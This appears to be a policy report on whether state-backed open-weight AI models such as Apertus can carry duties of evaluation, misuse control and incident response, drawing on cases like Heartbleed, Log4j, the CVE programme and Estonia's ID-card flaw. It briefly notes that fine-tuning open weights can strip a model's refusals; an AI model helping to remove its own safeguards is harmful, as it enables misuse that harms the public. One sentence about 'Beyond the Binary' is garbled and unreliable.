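# Can state-backed open AI models carry safety obligations as public infrastructure?

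## State-backed open models, public infrastructure and three safety duties

A state-backed open AI model is one that anyone may download and run, and that a government helped fund or a public institution built. One example is Switzerland's Apertus, which researchers at two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, trained on a national supercomputer and released for anyone to use, including companies. Governments that back such models usually want AI that handles their own languages well, keeps sensitive data in the country or does not depend on a foreign company's goodwill. Some developers of these models describe them as public infrastructure. Roads and water mains have inspectors, rules of use and repair crews, but it is less clear whether a published AI model can have anything comparable, because its developers lose control of it once they publish it.

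### Weights and degrees of openness

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and with some standard software they are enough to run it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) arranges models on a scale by how much the developer releases. At the closed end, nobody outside the company can use the model. Hosted services are further along the scale. Their weights stay on the operator's computers, and people send requests through an app or a programming interface. The operator can log, limit or refuse those requests. With an open-weight model, people download the weights and run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't see what they do with it.

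The term "open source", which many people use for such models, usually overstates how open they are. Most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and some attach conditions to the licence, as Meta does with its Llama models. A fully open model, such as Apertus, is an open-weight model whose developers also publish or document the data, code and methods. BLOOM, an earlier multilingual model, comes close, but Bengio and colleagues place it a step lower in openness because its licence restricts some uses.

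*Position*, a paper by Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) in favour of publicly run AI, points out that researchers without a model's training data and methods can observe its outputs but cannot verify its developer's safety claims.

Anyone who holds the weights can also change them. Fine-tuning, which is further training that alters how a finished model behaves, costs a fraction of what the original training did. People use it to teach a model legal drafting or a minority language. They can also use it to make the model stop refusing dangerous requests, which Bengio and colleagues consider much easier with open weights than with closed ones.

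### What counts as state backing

The *Sovereign AI Index* (2026), kept by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, lists government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. "Sovereign AI" usually means a government's effort to have AI computing, models or data under domestic control. To be listed, a project needs paperwork, such as a law or a grant agreement, and a material contribution from the state. That contribution can be money, investment by a sovereign wealth fund, free computing time or operation by a government-funded institution, but a minister's endorsement does not count.

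States back open models in different ways. South Korea's science ministry gave grants to a consortium led by the telecoms company SK Telecom, which bought its own chips, built A.X K1 and released the weights for free commercial use, according to CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*. France let the BigScience collaboration, led by the company Hugging Face, train BLOOM on the public supercomputer Jean Zay. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of 20 European institutions, has more than 10 million hours of processor time on four public supercomputers, Tan and colleagues report. In Abu Dhabi, a government research centre, the Technology Innovation Institute, makes the Falcon models. Lawfare lists Falcon's cost as undisclosed and its computing supplier as Amazon, so even a state-owned developer may rent its machines from a foreign company.

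These arrangements leave the state in different positions after the model is released. The Swiss universities are public bodies and still have the team that built Apertus. The Korean ministry has a grant agreement with a company, and the terms of that agreement determine what the ministry can ask for later. A grant of computing time does not, by itself, oblige a supercomputing centre to look after models trained there.

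### How many, how open and how large

CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 projects in 67 countries by mid-2026, up from one in January 2023. CNAS classes 59 percent of them as infrastructure (data centres, supercomputers and schemes for sharing computing time), 32 percent as models and 9 percent as data projects.

*Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, by Chavez (2026), one of the index's three compilers, gives the most detailed breakdown of the models. It uses data from January 2026, when the index held 139 projects, 50 of them language models. Of those 50, 43 had released their weights or promised to. Thirty-seven had already published them, 26 under permissive licences, which let people use and change the model more or less as they please, and 11 with restrictions such as a ban on commercial use. The other 6 had announced an open release that had not yet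 happened. Only three projects were clearly closed: one in Brazil, one in Oman for internal government use and a Vietnamese administrative pilot. Public information did not settle the status of the remaining four.

Despite their limits, the CNAS figures clearly show that governments backing a language model nearly always intend to release the weights openly. CNAS counts model projects with as little as $250,000 of public money, so as not to exclude poorer countries, and warns that projects at the announcement stage may never materialise. It also leaves out anything funded by the American or Chinese government.

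Most of these models are small, and many adapt an existing foreign model, usually an American one. About two-thirds of the models trained from scratch have fewer than 70 billion parameters (roughly, weights). By comparison, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion. CNAS judges that every from-scratch model on its list lags far behind the most capable systems.

That lowers the stakes for now. Bengio and colleagues accept that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), published jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, recommends only light measures for releases well below the frontier. But it also argues that an open model should trigger warnings at a lower level of capability than a closed one,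 because it has no gatekeeper to reduce the risk. And at least one of the state-backed models, A.X K1, is large, with 519 billion parameters.

### Software, public goods and infrastructure

Three terms overlap in discussions of these models, and the broadest is ordinary open-source software. Linux, which runs a large share of the world's servers, is the standard example. Its licence lets anyone use, study, change and pass on the code. Nobody has to show that the software benefits society, and the licence doesn't require anyone to maintain it.

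A digital public good is open software, data, content or AI that meets the published standard of the Digital Public Goods Alliance, whose 60 members include governments. The Alliance's *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods* takes the definition from the UN Secretary-General, under which the item must follow privacy law, do no harm and serve the UN's development goals. The Alliance's examples include Software Heritage, an archive of more than 27 billion files from software projects.

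The Digital Public Goods Alliance sets a strict test for AI systems. Its chief technology officer, Mirón Torres (2025), writes in *AI systems as digital public goods* that developers must publish all the data they used to train and test the system, along with the code and weights. They must also document how they looked for bias, security problems and possible misuse, and what they did about them. A team that releases only weights therefore fails, however liberal its licence. The Alliance's *DPG Registry* listed three AI systems among 243 entries in mid-2026. In *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs*, Gimpel and Mirón Torres (2026) concede that the rule excludes some useful systems trained on sensitive data, but they would rather develop better ways to govern such data than relax the rule in advance.

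Digital public infrastructure consists of systems that people operate. OECD's *Digital public infrastructure for digital governments* defines it as shared, secure, interoperable digital systems that support public and private services across society. India is the usual example, with separate national layers for identity, payments and data exchange. The software may or may not be open, but it counts as infrastructure because a great many services stop working when it fails.

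A language model fits none of these terms neatly. People who call one infrastructure tend to mean either that others build on it or that a public institution should provide and maintain it. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the announcement of the model's latest version, uses the first sense when it refers to "a sovereign AI infrastructure" and lists what has been built on it so far: a translation service in Ticino's cantonal government, research tools for a newsroom in Basel, and a medical model. Tan and colleagues take the second view, comparing AI to highways, libraries, water and electricity. They want accountable institutions to host and maintain models as well as train them.

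A model can become infrastructure in the first sense without anyone planning it, if enough people download it. Becoming infrastructure in the second sense requires an institution with staff and a budget. Tan and colleagues stress that model weights do nothing until somebody supplies computers, engineers and an interface, unlike Linux, which needs only an ordinary computer. The slogan "AI as public infrastructure" combines both senses, but the safety question depends on the second. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report, includes a related warning in its foreword that "open" describes a system's licence, while "public good" describes who benefits from it.

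### Three duties and what it takes to carry them

Evaluation means testing what harm a model could do or help someone to do. Somebody has to run the tests while a bad result can still delay or stop the release, and again later, when people find new ways to use or alter the model. Tests of an open-weight model also need to cover altered versions, since anyone who downloads it can fine-tune it for harmful ends. Tse and colleagues ask developers to do this to their own model first and measure what it can then do. They also ask for a comparison with tools that people can already get, because a new model adds little risk if it only repeats what is cheap and available elsewhere.

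Misuse control is any measure that makes harmful use harder. Someone has to decide where to apply each measure and keep it working. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it, or train the model to refuse certain requests. A licence can forbid certain uses, which restrains people who respect licences or whom someone is willing to sue. The operator of a hosted service can verify users' identities, screen their requests and close their accounts.

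Incident response begins with a place to send reports of harm or flaws. Someone then has to read the reports, work out what went wrong, warn the model's users, limit the damage and issue a repair. Incident reporting, which Bengio and colleagues define as documenting and sharing cases where an AI system failed or someone misused it, covers only the start of this process.

Four conditions must hold for a body to carry any of these duties. The first is that an identifiable body must answer for the duty, and open models often lack one. Tse and colleagues treat who is responsible when someone modifies a published model for harmful purposes as an open question. Stinckwich and colleagues recommend "responsibility maps" that would set out who answers for what between the developer and the final user, along with a way for injured people to seek redress. Gimpel and Mirón Torres replied that such mapping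 is a job for the whole ecosystem, which for now leaves no specific body responsible.

The body also needs people who can test this kind of model, computers to test it on, and a way to get warnings and repairs to users. Its funding has to continue after the model is trained, so a grant that covers only training is not enough. Tan and colleagues observe that safety work requires sustained investment, which volunteers and underfunded organisations cannot reliably provide.

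Finally, an outside authority, such as a regulator, a court or a funder with the right contract, must be able to compel the body to act. The Digital Public Goods Alliance, for comparison, reviews each listing every year, but the most it can do to a developer is remove the listing. Without an outside authority, a developer may still do the work well but may stop when the budget gets tight.

### Services and copies

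Apertus is available both as a service and as a downloadable file. A nonprofit, the Public AI Inference Utility, runs it on donated computers and lets people use it for free. If someone discovered that the model gave out dangerous instructions, the utility's staff could block the requests, replace the model for every user at once or shut the service down. The canton of Ticino runs its own copy, so its translators would get a corrected version when the canton's staff installed one. A person who had downloaded the original release to a laptop could keep it for as long as they liked, because EPFL and ETH Zurich cannot access that laptop.

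Tse and colleagues start from this difference. Much of the standard advice on managing AI risk, they note, assumes that the developer can restrict access, monitor use and roll a release back, and publication takes all of that out of the developer's hands. A closed model can become an open one at any time, but nobody can make the reverse journey. Bengio and colleagues add a partial remedy: the websites that host models can take a dangerous one down, which puts off many casual users. Determined people will find a copy somewhere else. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 report on open-weight AI, likewise concludes that *Beyond the Binary* (2026)

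's own subject, a model with public weights, is beyond recall once it is out.

Copies also cross borders, which is why *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the misuse of open-weight models a shared international interest. A Swiss authority can give orders to a Swiss university, but not to someone who downloaded the model in another country.

Publishing a model's weights affects the three duties unequally. It helps evaluation in one respect, because researchers anywhere can examine the model without permission, which makes it more likely that someone will find a serious flaw. Misuse control can no longer rely on measures that run on the operator's computers. It depends on what the developer built into the data and weights, and on whatever protection the licence provides. After an incident, the developer can still issue warnings but can no longer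 impose a repair.

Nobody can recall old copies of Linux either. Its maintainers publish a fix and hope that people install it. People usually have a good reason to, because the flaw exposes their own machines to attack. Users of a model that makes translation mistakes or leaks their data also have a good reason to update. That incentive is missing for misuse, because someone who wants a model's help with a crime gains nothing from a version that refuses and will go on using the old one.

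## Case histories: funding and maintaining shared open-source software

Before a fix can be published in the hope that people install it, somebody has to write it. For a long time, volunteers or very small teams did this work for much of the software that the internet depends on, and governments and companies mostly found this out when something broke. Since 2014, they have tried solutions ranging from emergency donations to a state-owned company. These efforts are a useful precedent for maintaining an open model once its weights are public, though they fit some parts of a model much better than others.

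### OpenSSL and Log4j

OpenSSL is a free software library that websites use to encrypt their traffic. In April 2014 engineers at Google and at the Finnish company Codenomicon, working separately, found a flaw in it that became known as Heartbleed. OpenSSL let one computer send another a short message and ask for it back, to confirm that the connection was still open, but it didn't check that the message was as long as the sender claimed. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, which sometimes included passwords and encryption keys. Roughly half a million websites had the flaw.

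A volunteer had contributed the faulty code at the end of 2011. A colleague reviewed it and missed the mistake, and nobody else reported it for two years, although anyone could have read the code. The project had one full-time developer at the time. Steve Marquess, who ran its foundation, wrote that donations usually came to about $2,000 a year and that most of the money came from consulting for companies that wanted particular features. Hardly anyone was paying for review of the library's existing code.

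Within weeks, about a dozen technology companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to a new Linux Foundation fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative, which paid for two full-time OpenSSL developers and a security audit. The fix for the flaw was only a few lines of code, but it was slow to reach people's machines. In early 2017 Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, still found nearly 200,000 that were vulnerable.

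Log4j is a component that Java programs use to record what they do. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, an American nonprofit. In 2013 they accepted a contributed feature that let log entries fetch information from elsewhere on a network. In November 2021 a security engineer at Alibaba told them that, because of this feature, anyone who could get the right line of text into a log could take over the computer. The flaw became public in December, before most users had a fix. The volunteers released a repair within days, found that it was incomplete and released several more before the end of the month.

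The US government then made Log4j the first case for its new Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts. The board's July 2022 report found that much of the trouble arose outside the project. Many organisations didn't know they were running Log4j, because it had come inside products they had bought, and the makers of free software have no customer list. One federal department spent 33,000 hours responding. The board thought a security specialist might have caught the flaw in 2013, but the volunteers had no access to one. The board expected vulnerable copies to stay in use for a decade or longer.

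Log4j had a responsible body and people able to write a fix, but it lacked steady funding for review, and no authority could make users install the fix. The board could only make recommendations. In January 2025, less than three years after setting it up, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members.

### Audits and bounties in the European Union

Heartbleed also prompted two members of the European Parliament, Julia Reda and Max Andersson, to seek EU money for checking the open-source software that European institutions use. The first round of the resulting project, EU-FOSSA (Free and Open Source Software Audit), had a budget of €1 million. The European Commission asked the public which programs to inspect, and contractors then audited two, the Apache web server and the password manager KeePass, and found no critical flaws in either.

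A second round, with €2.6 million, added bug bounties, cash rewards for reporting flaws. From January 2019 the Commission offered them on about 15 programs, including the video player VLC and PuTTY, a tool for logging in to remote computers. Anyone who also supplied a fix could earn 20 percent extra. A VLC release that June contained more security fixes than any before it, and the lead developer, Jean-Baptiste Kempf, credited the bounties.

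The 20 percent bonus points to a weakness in the scheme. A bounty pays the person who finds a flaw, but the maintainers still have to read every report, reject mistaken ones and write most of the repairs. If they are volunteers, a successful bounty programme gives them more unpaid work. EU-FOSSA also had an end date. The Commission's open-source office ran another set of bounties in 2022, but these also paid for reports of flaws and left upkeep to the projects. A one-off audit, like a single evaluation of a model before release, covers only one version at one moment.

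### Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency

The German government pays to maintain shared open-source software. Its economics ministry set up the Sovereign Tech Fund in 2022, and the fund had backed 60 technology projects by the time the government decided to turn it into a company, according to heise online's *More than funding*. The new company, the Sovereign Tech Agency, took over the fund's staff in November 2024.

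The Sovereign Tech Agency is a German limited company (GmbH) wholly owned by SPRIND, the federal government's agency for breakthrough innovation. According to its audited accounts, the *Prüfungsbericht Jahresabschluss und Lagebericht für das Geschäftsjahr 2024*, a ministry has a contract with SPRIND that runs from 2024 to 2027, SPRIND subcontracts the work to the Sovereign Tech Agency, and the Sovereign Tech Agency hires developers. Every step is a purchase of services, which is probably why the company's entry in the German parliament's register of lobbyists (Lobbyregister, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) shows no public grants above €10,000 for 2025, although nearly all its money comes from the state.

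The agency's main task, according to the accounts, is to identify critical basic technologies and commission developers to secure and improve them. Maintainers can also apply. The selection criteria include how many other programs depend on a component, how short of resources it is and whether the public has an interest in it. The agency then agrees a list of work with the maintainers, or with a company or nonprofit that employs them, and pays for it. It has funded the GNOME desktop (about €1 million), the FreeBSD operating system, the file-transfer tool curl and Log4j, which the accounts cite as proof of how fragile such components are. Since 2025, a fellowship programme has also paid individual maintainers.

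The yearly budget is less clear. *More than funding* put the total made available by late 2024 at €23.5 million and mentioned a planned rise to €29 million in the next federal budget, which could be either an annual sum or a running total. Applicants had asked for €114 million, nearly five times what the fund had handed out. The company's 2024 accounts don't show a full year's budget because they cover only its start-up months. They record €551,000 for bought-in services, mostly from IT contractors, and €231,000 for staff. The company had also committed to a further €2.1 million of IT work.

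In 2026 the agency still has the same two directors, but its client is now the digital ministry. Its funding is secure until the end of 2027. The directors expect an extension and moderate growth, but acknowledge that anything after that date depends heavily on politics. They also plan a supervisory board. The agency sits on an expert group for the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, and takes part in a consortium for shared digital infrastructure that France, Italy, Germany and the Netherlands helped to found in 2025.

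Of the funders described so far, this one comes closest to paying for maintenance as a permanent job, though it currently funds the work for only three years at a time. A contract also gives the state more say than a donation does, because the agency can withhold payment for work that maintainers don't deliver. But that influence ends with the contract and doesn't extend to the people who use the software.

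### X-Road's joint institute

Estonia introduced X-Road in 2001 so that government databases could query one another securely over the internet. Finland later adopted the same software. In 2017 the two countries founded the Nordic Institute for Interoperability Solutions (NIIS), a nonprofit association in Tallinn, to manage the shared core, rather than develop separate versions and fix the same flaws twice. Iceland became the third full member in 2021.

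The member states govern the institute together, pay for it through annual contributions and agree on what it should build next. Its small permanent staff manages the development plan, hires software companies to write the code, and publishes the result under a licence that lets anyone use it. Each country runs its own installation of X-Road through a national agency, which has to deal with any breakdowns. If a flaw in the shared code is the cause, the institute issues a corrected version, which also benefits countries that use the software without contributing.

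The institute therefore gives the code a named owner, a standing staff and several funders, so a budget cut by one government wouldn't necessarily end the work. Governments could divide the work on a language model similarly. A joint body could keep the data and training code and employ the people who understand them, while each state hosts its own copy of the model. It is unclear how far this arrangement scales. NIIS has three members, all small, wealthy countries in the same part of Europe, and the agencies that install its updates have technical staff and an obvious reason to stay current. A consortium of 20 institutions would find it harder to agree on priorities, and most people who download a model will have no relationship with its owners.

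### The CVE catalogue

Repairs are easier to organise when everyone agrees which flaw they are talking about. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme (CVE) gives each publicly known software flaw a number, such as CVE-2014-0160 for Heartbleed. Security scanners, software makers and governments around the world use these numbers. MITRE, an American nonprofit, runs the programme's secretariat, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, pays for it.

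On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract to run the CVE programme would expire the next day. It told KrebsOnSecurity that the existing CVE list would stay online but that it would add no new flaws after 16 April (*Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database*, 2025). On the night of 15 April CISA used an option in the contract to extend it (Nextgov, *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse*, 2025). In the same 24 hours, members of the CVE Board, the outside experts and officials who guide the programme, announced a nonprofit that could take it over (Security Boulevard, *CISA at the Last Minute Extends Funding for Crucial MITRE CVE Program*, 2025).

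CISA later denied that money had been the problem and called the episode "a contract administration issue". If so, the case is more worrying, because even a programme with a willing funder came within hours of stopping over paperwork. The work of assigning numbers was already shared among 453 authorised organisations, but the central service still depended on a single contract between an agency and a nonprofit.

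The extension ran for 11 months. According to the minutes of its meeting on 21 January 2026, the CVE Board (2026) heard that there was no "funding cliff" in March. One member again asked to see the contract between MITRE and CISA, and the secretariat again replied that it couldn't provide it, so the board, which guides the catalogue, could not check the terms of its funding.

By March the two parties had renegotiated. Brumfield (2026), in *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis*, reported that the new contract removed the approaching expiry date. Unnamed sources said that the programme had moved from discretionary spending to a protected line in CISA's budget, and CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, told CSO Online (2026) that it was "fully funded". The United States still pays for the programme, which is used worldwide.

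Those terms rest on an agency's budget decisions, and some members of Congress want to back them with a law. In June, *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described a plan to attach one to the annual defence bill, and runZero (2026), a security company, reported that the House Rules Committee had cleared an amendment on the programme for consideration. In August, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that CISA welcomed a firmer legal basis but warned against rigid rules that would make the programme harder to adapt. Board members had raised the same concern in January.

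The CVE program's workload is growing. O'Flaherty (2026), in *CISA’s CVE program shake-up*, reports more than 67,000 new entries by mid-September 2026 and a forecast of 96,000 for the year. The article attributes the growth largely to researchers using AI to find flaws. The program's budget could be too small for this workload even if it is safe from cancellation.

### The software that runs open models

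A downloaded model needs a program to run it. One of the most widely used is llama.cpp, a free, open-source program that the developer Georgi Gerganov started in March 2023 so that people could run Meta's LLaMA models on ordinary computers. Popular tools such as Ollama and LM Studio depend on it. In *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center*, Lee, Li and Widder (2026) studied who maintains it. They sorted all 7,681 changes accepted up to March 2026 by the part of the program they affected, and traced each contributor's employer where they could.

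By then llama.cpp supported 104 families of models. Each family needs its own code to load and run it, because designs differ. Lee and colleagues looked at the 69 families with at least five accepted changes and found that the typical model owner had contributed none of those changes. Owners did 6.7 percent of the work on their own models, llama.cpp's core team did 34.4 percent, and people whose employer the researchers couldn't identify did 30.2 percent. Only seven companies, including IBM, Google and Tencent, had contributed any code for their own models.

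Chip makers behave differently. The median hardware type had 40 accepted changes to its code, compared with 5 for the median model family. Makers such as Intel and Huawei have an evident interest in this code, since a chip that runs popular models is easier to sell. But the most heavily used hardware code, for Nvidia's chips, comes mainly from people outside Nvidia. Its largest individual contributor is a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology who works on it in a private capacity. This looks much like OpenSSL before 2014, when companies paid for the features they needed and left the shared maintenance to a few individuals.

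The project's funding also followed a familiar pattern. Gerganov founded a company in 2023 with money from two technology investors, which supported the work for a while but gave the project no permanent home. In February 2026 he and the core team joined Hugging Face, the company that runs the main website for sharing open models, as employees. Llama.cpp kept its open licence. Lee and colleagues worry that one company now influences where people find models, how they convert them and what software they use to run them. The move was probably good for maintenance, since the core team now has full-time jobs there.

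The 6.7 percent figure could be too low, because someone who works for a model developer but contributes from a personal account may count as unaffiliated. Counting accepted changes also gives a spelling correction the same weight as a month's work. Neither problem seems large enough to account for the gap.

State-backed models are in the same position as other models. Academic institutions account for 20 of the model designs that llama.cpp supports, and companies from places such as South Korea and the United Arab Emirates account for one or two each. Lee and colleagues propose requiring anyone who releases a model above a certain size to supply tested code for running it, including on hardware other than Nvidia's. They also want public money for shared tools, modelled on an American National Science Foundation programme that funds organisations maintaining open-source software. A ministry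 could require the tested code in its grant agreements without a new law.

### What can be repaired like code

Much of a model project is ordinary software. This includes the program that runs the model, scripts that convert the model between formats, conversation templates, test suites, documentation and the code that cleaned the training data. All of these can have flaws like Heartbleed. In 2024, for example, the company Databricks reported that an attacker could use a specially made file to exploit errors in the code that reads llama.cpp's model files. The maintainers fixed the code, and users had to update the program but could keep their models. An agency like Germany's could pay for such work under its existing approach.

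Fixing the weights is different from fixing ordinary code. A developer who knew about Heartbleed could point to the missing check and add it. If a model gives dangerous advice, no single line in the file is at fault, so the developers have to change its behaviour through more training. How much training they need depends on where the problem comes from. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, distinguish pre-training, in which a model learns language and general knowledge from an enormous body of text, from post-training, in which developers teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

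Faults from post-training are comparatively cheap to correct. The team adjusts its examples, trains again from a saved version and publishes new weights. But nobody can review the difference between the old and new weights by reading it, as they could a change to OpenSSL's code. Training that fixes one behaviour can also disturb others, so the team has to repeat its evaluation, and funding for the repair has to cover that testing.

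The comparison with software maintenance is weakest for pre-training. If the training text contained personal records or instructions for making a weapon, further training can discourage the model from repeating them, but removing them reliably requires cleaning the data and training again from the start. That takes the original data, a supercomputer and people who remember how the first run worked. A maintenance contract with a few developers won't cover this, and the old model may be out of date by the time the new one is ready.

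Corrections also spread less easily among models than among software. A company that has modified OpenSSL can usually copy a security fix into its own version, but a team that has fine-tuned a model for legal drafting normally has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected base model and test the result. People also shrink models to fit smaller computers and use them to train other models, and the resulting models keep the fault until somebody rebuilds them.

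Few volunteers may be available to help maintain open models. Research that Linåker and colleagues review found that communities on Hugging Face gather around a new model and soon move on to the next. It also found that work on published models mostly aims to improve performance, whereas software maintainers spend much of their time fixing bugs. German funding worked partly because curl and FreeBSD already had maintainers to hire. For most models, only the original team could do the maintenance, so a funder would have to keep that team employed. A standing body like NIIS would therefore suit the weights better than a fund that pays for individual pieces of work.

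### What famous cases leave out

People remember Heartbleed and Log4j because both went badly wrong. Thousands of other components have one unpaid maintainer and have never caused an emergency, so a funder can't use these two cases to estimate how likely neglect is to end in disaster. Nor can a funder infer from them how many serious flaws are still undiscovered. In 2024 an attacker put a back door into XZ Utils, a compression tool, after spending about two years winning the trust of its lone maintainer. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, caught it early because he noticed that logins were taking half a second too long.

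The successes are no more representative. After Heartbleed, OpenSSL got both money and attention from security researchers, and it is hard to say which helped more. Germany's agency can list the work it paid for, but the list doesn't show how many flaws would have gone unfixed without the funding. A fair test would follow similar projects with and without funding for several years and count the serious flaws in each group. A funder that receives requests for five times the money it has could run this test by choosing at random among applicants it rates equally. Even then, the result would apply only to users who want the repair, which excludes people misusing a model.

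## Case histories: accountability and emergency repair in national digital systems

A maintainer who fixes open-source software has to wait for people to install the fix, but the operator of a national identity system can refuse to accept anything unrepaired, as Estonia did with 760,000 identity cards in 2017. That gives the operator a great deal of power over people who can't switch to another system. In India, judges and the national auditor have tried for years to keep a much larger system, Aadhaar, in check. Both countries run their own systems. MOSIP, which is open identity software, is closer to an open AI model because one team writes it and other governments run it.

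### Estonia's flawed identity cards

An Estonian identity card contains a chip with two private keys, which are secret numbers. The owner uses one to log in to websites and the other to sign documents. Each private key has a matching public key, and a certificate links that public key to the owner's name. A private company, SK ID Solutions, issues the certificates. According to the University of Tartu's *Mobile-ID and smart cards by the example of Estonian ID-card* (2022), the signing software checks the company's server every time to confirm that the certificate is still valid, and a signature made with an invalid certificate has no legal force.

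For Estonian ID cards issued from October 2014, an attacker could work out the private key from the public key, which should be impossible in practice. Private keys of this type come from two very large prime numbers, which the chip should choose at random. Infineon, the German manufacturer, used a shortcut that made the primes follow a pattern, leaving an attacker far fewer candidates to try. The University of Tartu cites an average cost of $20,000 in rented computing to break one card. *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case*, by Cybernetica, an Estonian security company that worked on the repair, puts the cost at about $1,000 in electricity for someone who already owns the computers. Breaking every card would have been very expensive, but a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service could have afforded to break a few carefully chosen ones.

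The Czech researchers who found the flaw told Infineon in February 2017. Estonia should then have heard from its suppliers or another EU government, but both channels failed. On 20 June, an affected Austrian health-service provider sent a memo to all EU member states. According to *sec-certs* (2023), a study of security certification, the memo named a company that had built the chip into its products instead of the chip's manufacturer. Estonian officials didn't connect the memo with their own cards. *ROCA Vulnerability and State-Provided Electronic Identification* (Valtna-Dvořák, 2020) analysed 32 interviews with people who handled the crisis, some of whom alleged that Infineon's representative had denied in June that the Austrian problem concerned Estonia.

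On 30 August the researchers contacted the Estonian Information System Authority, the agency responsible for the card's software, through people they knew there. This depended on goodwill, with no legal power behind it. Estonian law required certificate companies to report security incidents within 24 hours, but nobody had broken into anything. Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees said that neither EU nor Estonian law had a procedure for a serious flaw that no one had yet exploited. A rule that covers only incidents would leave the same gap when researchers discover a dangerous ability in a published AI model.

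The authority publicly disclosed the vulnerability six days later, a few weeks before municipal elections in which people could vote online with their cards. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Possible Security Vulnerability Detected in the Estonian ID-card Chip* (2017) put the number of affected cards at almost 750,000 and announced that it had restricted access to the directory of public keys. Until then, anyone could look up a person's certificate by their identity code. The restriction didn't fix any keys, but it made compiling a list of targets harder. The notice cited no statute for the restriction. The government could impose it because the directory was a single online service that its operator could switch off.

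EDRi, a network of European digital-rights groups, criticised how the authorities handled the problem. The timeline in its *Estonian eID article* (2017) includes an official assurance from 5 September that the risk was "not enough to cancel the cards". Later events undermined the assurance, but it was defensible at the time because the details of the attack were still secret, no repair existed, and people used the card for close to 5,000 public and private services, many of which had no paper alternative.

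Cybernetica estimated that replacing every card would take at least a year. But the chip could also run elliptic-curve cryptography, which the flaw didn't affect, and Estonia already had a way to update cards remotely. The Estonian Information System Authority's *Remote updating of Estonian ID card certificates begins today* (2016) had announced a system for renewing certificates from a home computer with a card reader, originally to bring older certificates up to date. The 2017 update replaced part of the chip's software, had the chip generate new keys and requested the certificate company's approval for them. Remote renewal opened on 25 October, but the servers couldn't handle the demand. By the evening of 2 November, only about 40,000 people had renewed, online or in person, according to ERR News' *Government to suspend ID card certificates with security risk at midnight*.

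By then the researchers had published their full paper, which showed that the attack was easier than Estonian officials had believed. Taimar Peterkop, director general of the Information System Authority, said that malware for it was already available, although he didn't know whether it worked. On 2 November the cabinet met for more than five hours and endorsed a proposal from the authority and the Police and Border Guard Board to block the certificates. The board told cardholders that its director general had signed the decision the same day. The decision took effect at midnight on 3 November.

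The *Electronic Identification and Trust Services for Electronic Transactions Act* (2016), published in the state gazette Riigi Teataja, provides the legal power to suspend certificates. Under Section 17, a certificate company may suspend a certificate if it suspects that someone could use the private key without the owner's consent, and must do so if the Information System Authority asks. The company must promptly tell the cardholder about the suspension. Anyone who causes a suspension without a legal basis, deliberately or through gross negligence, must pay for the damage.

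For the first three days, only about 35,000 people who needed the card for their work, such as doctors and court officials, could renew. The government explained on ID.ee (2017), the state's website for the card, that this would keep essential services running. Everyone else could renew from 6 November, at home or at a police office. ERR News' *18,000 people unable to update their ID cards remotely* reported that around 18,000 cards were too old for the remote system, so their owners had to go in person. By 28 March 2018, 471,000 cards had been renewed, 339,000 of them remotely, according to the Estonian Information System Authority's *ID-cards can be renewed until late Saturday night* (2018).

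On 1 April the state, acting under the law on identity documents, revoked the certificates of almost 300,000 cards that their owners had not renewed. Most of those cards had not been used online for a year, and many belonged to children. The Estonian Information System Authority's *The majority of electronically used ID-cards were renewed* (2018) gives a final count of 494,000 renewals, or 95 percent of the cards used electronically. The Authority knew of no case in which anyone had exploited the flaw.

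Estonia's technical means were excellent, though partly through luck. *Estonia Offers Recommendations in the Light of eID Vulnerability* (2018), the Information System Authority's later review, acknowledges that the damage would have been much worse if the chip had supported only one type of cryptography. The power to compel was also clear. Responsibility was the weak point, because the police board issued the cards, the Information System Authority looked after the software, and the two answered to different ministries. During the crisis, the Authority's managers debated whether they were the right people to lead. Valtna-Dvořák's interviewees thought the improvised arrangement worked because everyone knew everyone else, which a larger country can't count on.

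They also described funding for electronic identity as scattered among institutions. Recovering money from a supplier is slow and uncertain. In a separate case, Estonia discovered that Gemalto, the card manufacturer, had breached its contract by generating some keys outside the chip. The state demanded €152 million and settled in 2021 for €2.2 million.

The chips in suspended cards could still produce signatures, but banks and government offices checked with the central server and rejected them. This gave cardholders who wanted to file a tax return a strong reason to renew. A language model running on someone's laptop doesn't check with a server before it answers, and usually nobody else has to accept the answer for it to be useful.

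### Aadhaar and the limits on its operator

India's Aadhaar gives residents a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph. More than 1.3 billion people have one. To confirm a customer's identity, a ration shop sends the number and a fingerprint to a central database, which returns a yes or a no.

India ran its Aadhaar identity system for years before a law established who was responsible for it. The government created the Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) by executive order in 2009, and UIDAI had enrolled close to a billion people by the time Parliament passed the Aadhaar Act in March 2016. The Act made UIDAI a statutory authority responsible for securing the database and regulating the organisations that use it.

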